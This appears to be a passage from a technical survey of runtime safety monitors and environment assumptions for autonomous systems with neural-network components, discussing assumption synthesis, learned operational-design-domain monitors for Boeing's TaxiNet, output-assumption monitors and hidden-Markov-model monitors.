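More recent work has made assumptions weaker and faster to compute. In *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis*, Anand, Mallik and colleagues (2023) require an assumption to have three properties. It must be *sufficient* for the system to win wherever it could win with the environment's cooperation. It must be *implementable*, meaning the environment can satisfy it whatever the system does. It must also be *permissive*, meaning it excludes no run that satisfies the specification. In the toy example, GF x has all three properties. The mined Ψ is not permissive, because it excludes a run in which the road repeatedly clears and closes and the car drives each time it is clear.

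Their algorithm builds assumptions from simple conditions on the environment's moves. The environment must never make certain moves, must make others only finitely often, or, if certain states keep recurring, must keep making at least one move from a given group. The last condition can require that at least one of two moves keeps happening, where the 2008 method would have to require a particular one. The problem is also easier because the algorithm doesn't have to find a smallest assumption. Its running time grows at most with the fourth power of the number of states.

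Anand and colleagues compared their tool, SIMPA, with their own reimplementation of GIST, an earlier tool based on the 2008 approach. SIMPA was faster on all 230 benchmark games, averaging 65 seconds to GIST's 1,079. GIST exceeded the one-hour limit on 59 games and found no sufficient assumption for another 20.

These assumptions are poorly suited to Seshia's monitors. If an assumption excludes no successful run, its violation means that the specification will fail on the current run. That eliminates false alarms, but the alarm sounds too late for a driver to prevent the failure. The fairness conditions can't trigger an alarm at all. Anand and colleagues intended the assumptions for designing several components together, where one component's assumption becomes a requirement on another.

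Nayak's doctoral thesis, *Permissive Assumptions in Logical Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), extends the work in directions closer to Seshia's. One part deals with robots that adapt to the people around them and ask for cooperation only when they need it. Another develops controllers whose decisions depend on "prophecies", which are assumptions about the possible futures of the physical system. An algorithm learns the prophecies from representative models, and the controller checks them efficiently at run time on new models. This restores the run-time checking in Seshia's proposal, but the controller checks a model of the physical system, whereas Seshia's monitor needs only sensor readings.

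## How has the idea been used for systems with learned components?

Seshia's formal problem assumes that engineers know the rules by which a system changes state and produces outputs. In a neural network, those rules are encoded in thousands or millions of numerical parameters, and nobody can tell from reading them where the network will fail. The 2014 algorithm doesn't help, because the network already exists and was usually trained on data without a specification. The algorithm's graph would also be too large to build. If each move by the environment is a camera image, even black-and-white images of 100 by 100 pixels give 2^10,000 possible moves.

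Seshia's group therefore treated the network as a black box. They ran the whole system many times in a simulator, recorded which runs failed, and trained a monitor to recognize the conditions that came before a failure. But a simulator needs a model of the environment, which introspection was supposed to make unnecessary.

The *operational design domain* (ODD) of a system or component is the set of conditions under which it is meant to operate safely. A carmaker might write one by hand, such as "divided highways in daylight". *Learning Monitorable Operational Design Domains for Assured Autonomy*, a 2022 paper by Hazem Torfah, Seshia and three colleagues, defines a learned component's ODD as the conditions under which using the component does not endanger the system. An ODD monitor predicts from recent observations whether the system is about to leave those conditions. It resembles a monitor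 for Ψ, but Ψ must logically imply Φ, while a learned monitor only has to be right most of the time.

### Taxiing by camera

*Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) applied the approach to an experimental Boeing system that steers an airplane along a runway. The system's neural network, TaxiNet, uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the cross-track error (CTE), the plane's distance left or right of the centerline. A controller uses that estimate to steer. The researchers had no information about the images used to train the network.

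Their specification was

F_[0,10] G (CTE < 2.5)

The plane must come within 2.5 meters of the centerline in the first 10 seconds and stay that close for the rest of the run. The group described the environment in its Scenic language to generate runs. A Scenic program defines a distribution over scenes, from which a tool can draw any number of scenes.

| Feature | Range in the Scenic program |
|---|---|
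| Time of day | 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. |
| Rain | None in two thirds of runs, otherwise 25% to 100% |
| Clouds | Any of six types without rain, only three of them with rain |
| Starting position | Up to 8 meters either side of the centerline, up to 2,000 meters down the runway |
| Starting direction | Up to 30 degrees to the left or right |

VerifAI, an open-source toolkit from the same group, draws scenes from the program, runs each one in the X-Plane flight simulator and checks whether the run meets the specification. The resulting table includes facts that a real plane couldn't observe, so the first step in preparing it to train a monitor, called projection, keeps only what the monitor can observe reliably in operation. Torfah and colleagues suggest using the weather and the time of day but leaving out the camera images and TaxiNet's estimates, since those are what the monitor is meant to check.

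VerifAI then cuts each run into short windows, so that the monitor doesn't come to depend on how the run began or on events that no longer matter. It labels each window by what happened afterward. In the experiment, it skipped the 5 time steps after the window, called the *prediction horizon*, and checked the next 10. It labeled the window safe if the specification held in at least 8 of those 10. Engineers choose the horizon according to how long the backup plan takes, so it serves as the lead time. However, a failure can still occur before the horizon has passed.

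Identical windows can get opposite labels, either because the simulator isn't fully deterministic or because projection has removed the details that distinguished them. One cautious option is to label them all unsafe if any one is. Another option is to average how close each run came to a violation.

For the last step, learning, Torfah and colleagues used decision trees, which classify observations through a series of simple tests. Algorithms that fit the data exactly handle noise and large numbers of possible observations poorly, and even a coarse division of the TaxiNet features gives 6,144 combinations. The researchers weighted the errors so that the trees would miss fewer dangers, though they would also give more false alarms.

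They trained two monitors on data from 500 simulations. The first used only the weather, the time of day and the plane's starting configuration. It raised alarms mainly between noon and 6 p.m. in clear weather, when the plane's own shadow confused TaxiNet. The alarms were much rarer under heavy afternoon cloud, when there was no shadow. An earlier manual analysis had found the same weakness, and retraining the network on images from those conditions had removed it.

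Even with this monitor, the plane often left the centerline near the markers 1,000 feet down the runway, where black skid marks covered the white line. The second monitor therefore also received information about skid marks, in windows of 10 time steps. After 10 steps on the marks, it switched to a backup controller that steered the plane back to the center. It returned control to TaxiNet once the plane had passed the marks.

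The example shows that a learned monitor can find a real weakness in a network that nobody can inspect. Torfah and colleagues illustrate the results with sample runs and give no rates of missed or false alarms, so the example doesn't show how reliable the monitors are. The backup was a simple stand-in for a human pilot, and a real plane would need a way to detect skid marks without relying on the camera network, perhaps a map of the runway.

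Torfah and colleagues cite Seshia's 2019 paper but treat introspective environment modeling as a separate direction for future work, for cases where engineers can't easily write a Scenic program. They call the steps taken so far "very preliminary" and say the method still needs efficient algorithms and realistic sensor models.

### Mostly right, with high probability

Torfah and colleagues argue that monitors that never miss a danger are usually so conservative that people start to ignore the alarms. Their method allows both false alarms and missed dangers, but penalizes missed dangers more heavily. The resulting monitor is guaranteed to be *probably approximately correct*, meaning that, given enough simulation data, it will with high probability be right about most of the sequences it encounters.

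The 2022 paper, which also cites Seshia's, adds counterexample-guided refinement and conformance testing. A learning algorithm proposes a monitor, and a tester compares the monitor's verdicts with what happens in further simulations. The algorithm uses each disagreement as a counterexample to improve the monitor before the next test. Torfah and colleagues evaluated the method on an autonomous driving case study.

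A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, shows how much such testing can establish. If a monitor errs on a fraction p of m fresh, independent runs, the probability that its true error rate is at least p + ε is no more than

exp(−2mε²)

To be 99% sure that the true rate is at most one percentage point above the observed rate, engineers need about 23,000 runs. With 500 runs, the margin is almost 7 points. If they refine the monitor after a test, they need fresh runs for the next test. The true rate is also only the rate in the simulator, on scenes drawn from the same distribution. The TaxiNet program never draws a scene after 6 p.m., so adding runs would not show how the monitor performs at night.

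Later work from the group varies the learning method. In 2023 Torfah, Seshia and colleagues combined several learned monitors for an ODD into ensembles. In *Active Learning of Runtime Monitors Under Uncertainty* (Junges, Seshia and Torfah, 2024), the learning algorithm chooses its own queries, which can check whether a particular sequence of observations should trigger an alarm or whether a candidate monitor is correct. Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues, including Seshia and Torfah, train monitors that select among several learned controllers according to the context (2026).

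### An assumption about the network's output

Corina Păsăreanu and three colleagues took a different approach to TaxiNet in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. They do not cite Seshia's 2019 paper, and their algorithm adapts one that Păsăreanu published with Dimitra Giannakopoulou and Howard Barringer in 2002, so this line of work is older than introspective environment modeling. Still, it is closer to Seshia's formal problem than the learned monitors are.

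The analysis divides the system into two parts. The first contains the controller and a model of how the plane moves, both simple enough to analyze. The second contains the camera, the network and everything that might affect them. The analysis treats this second part as an environment that can send the controller any estimate, however wrong. The specification requires the plane to stay within 8 meters of the centerline and to turn no more than 35 degrees away from it. The algorithm finds the sequences of estimates that could lead to a violation and excludes them. The remaining sequences define the weakest assumption that the monitor can check from the estimates alone.

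In the coarsest version, the network outputs one of three positions (left, center or right) and one of three headings. Suppose the plane is in the center and pointing straight ahead, but the network estimates that it is on the left and pointing right. The controller steers straight, because a plane in that estimated state would already be returning to the center. The estimate is wrong but harmless, so the monitor allows it.

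If the network instead estimates that the plane is on the left and pointing straight, the controller turns right. In the model, this puts the plane on the right side of the taxiway, pointing right. Going straight would then take it off the taxiway, and another right turn would take it past the permitted angle. The monitor therefore accepts only estimates that make the controller turn left, and stops the system if the network produces any other estimate.

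This monitor has 7 states, while the model of the controller and plane has 99. With 101 ranges for position, the monitor has 301 states and the model has 92,709. Computing the larger monitor took 82 seconds on a MacBook Air. Păsăreanu and colleagues also used a probabilistic model checker, which analyzes every possible run of a model, to confirm that the monitored system never violates the two safety limits.

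The monitor keeps the plane safe but interrupts it often. To estimate how often it would stop the plane, the researchers measured the network's errors on 11,108 images. In the model they built from these measurements, the network mistakes a plane on the left for one in the center 68% of the time. The probability of a stop approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network.

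The guarantee depends on the model of the plane's motion. It doesn't depend on how often it rains or whether anyone thought of skid marks, because the monitor can catch dangerous estimates whatever their cause. The monitor's seven states correspond to the combinations of position and heading that the model plane can safely reach, so the monitor in effect calculates where the plane is from its past commands. A slippery surface or a strong crosswind could make that calculation wrong. The model also treats stopping the system as the end of the run, whereas a real plane keeps rolling and needs someone to take over. A learned monitor can miss dangers, but it can warn of bad conditions before the network has made a dangerous error.

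### When the monitor cannot see the true state

The most recent work tries to give learned monitors firmer guarantees when observations are ambiguous. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) describes the system and its sensors with a hidden Markov model, which moves between states with known probabilities. The monitor sees only observations, which may not identify the state. The paper cites the 2022 ODD work but not Seshia's 2019 paper.

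Its running example is a car that may be on a dry road, on ice or off the road. The sensor recognizes a dry road but can't distinguish ice from being off the road. After the observations "dry, icy", the probability that the car has left the road is 1/10. After "dry, icy, icy" it is 13/22, or about 59%. If an alarm should sound whenever the risk exceeds 25%, a monitor that reacts to two icy readings in a row is correct for sequences of up to three observations.

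Van der Maas and Junges learn monitors of this kind and prove that they make no errors on any sequence up to a chosen length, given the model and the alarm threshold. They verified monitors covering as many as 10^22 sequences. When they relied on conformance testing alone, with up to 100,000 samples per check, the learned monitors missed alarms in 6 of 38 benchmarks, which is a good reason not to rely on it where a single missed alarm could be disastrous. But proofs take much longer as the sequences grow. One check on a three-state version of the icy-road model took less than a second for sequences of up to 10 observations and about 21 minutes for up to 25.

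These proofs assume that the model's probabilities are known. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026), Skurka, Junges and colleagues learn them from simulated runs and represent each as an interval, which is wide where data are scarce. The monitor reports the highest risk consistent with all the intervals. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, it never reports a lower risk than an ideal monitor with the same observations would. Their paper also cites the 2022 work but not the 2019 proposal.

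In one benchmark, where a robot observes another robot's position, a monitor with single estimated probabilities understated the risk for almost half of the sequences, while the interval monitor almost always overstated it. The interval monitor was also slower, taking 20 milliseconds to assess a sequence of 12 observations on a related model with 2,161 states, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for the simpler monitor. Skurka and colleagues had not tried to optimize its speed, but it is too slow for a car that samples its sensors every 5 milliseconds. The method also worked poorly on larger models. On an airport model with 10,760 states, every method they tried gave estimates far from the ideal, and on one with 21,520 states the experiment did not finish within 12 hours.

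### Features that nobody varied

The main objection to monitors trained in a simulator is that they can use only the features their designers included, so they can still miss variables that the designers didn't list.

The TaxiNet experiment ran into this problem. Its Scenic program did not mention skid marks, but X-Plane happened to draw them on the runway. The researchers learned that the marks mattered when people looked at the failed runs and worked out the cause. If the simulated runway had been clean, the first monitor would have looked better than it was.

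Skurka and colleagues deliberately tested a similar case by withholding some of the system's variables from the learning algorithm, which meant their proof that the monitor converges to the ideal one no longer applied. In a model of the game snakes and ladders, even the interval monitor sometimes understated the risk, though less often than the monitor with single probabilities. Wide intervals therefore give only partial protection against missing variables.

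Engineers can reduce how much depends on the simulator. *ScenicProver*, by Vin, Horowitz and colleagues including Seshia (2025), combines simulation with proofs and sensor manufacturers' guarantees. Its example is an emergency braking system that takes the median of three distance measurements, from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker does so if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three measurements are accurate, so the median must be accurate whatever the camera reports. Engineers can prove this case and run simulations only for the others. With the same amount of computing, this approach gave stronger guarantees than testing the whole system at once. But the manufacturers also had to decide which conditions to list.

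A monitor can also watch for inputs unlike anything in the training data. Kueffner, Lukina and colleagues, in *Into the unknown*, study monitors for image classifiers and similar networks that encounter classes they were never trained on. Such monitors could detect some unexpected situations, but an unfamiliar object may be harmless, and a network can be wrong about a scene that looks familiar.

The approach of Păsăreanu and colleagues answers the objection best where it applies, because it needs no list of what might cause the network to make errors. However, its specification covers only the plane's position and heading. If a baggage cart were on the centerline, a perfectly accurate TaxiNet would steer the plane into it without violating the assumption.

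The ODD monitors from 2021 and 2022, the TaxiNet output monitor and the Markov-model monitors do not revise their assumptions during operation. The Markov-model monitors update their estimate of the current risk with every observation, but the model behind that estimate stays fixed. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) proposes a slower kind of updating, in which monitors record situations that the training data did not cover and engineers use these records to improve the design. The system could then handle such a situation better the next time, but it would still depend on its old assumptions the first time.
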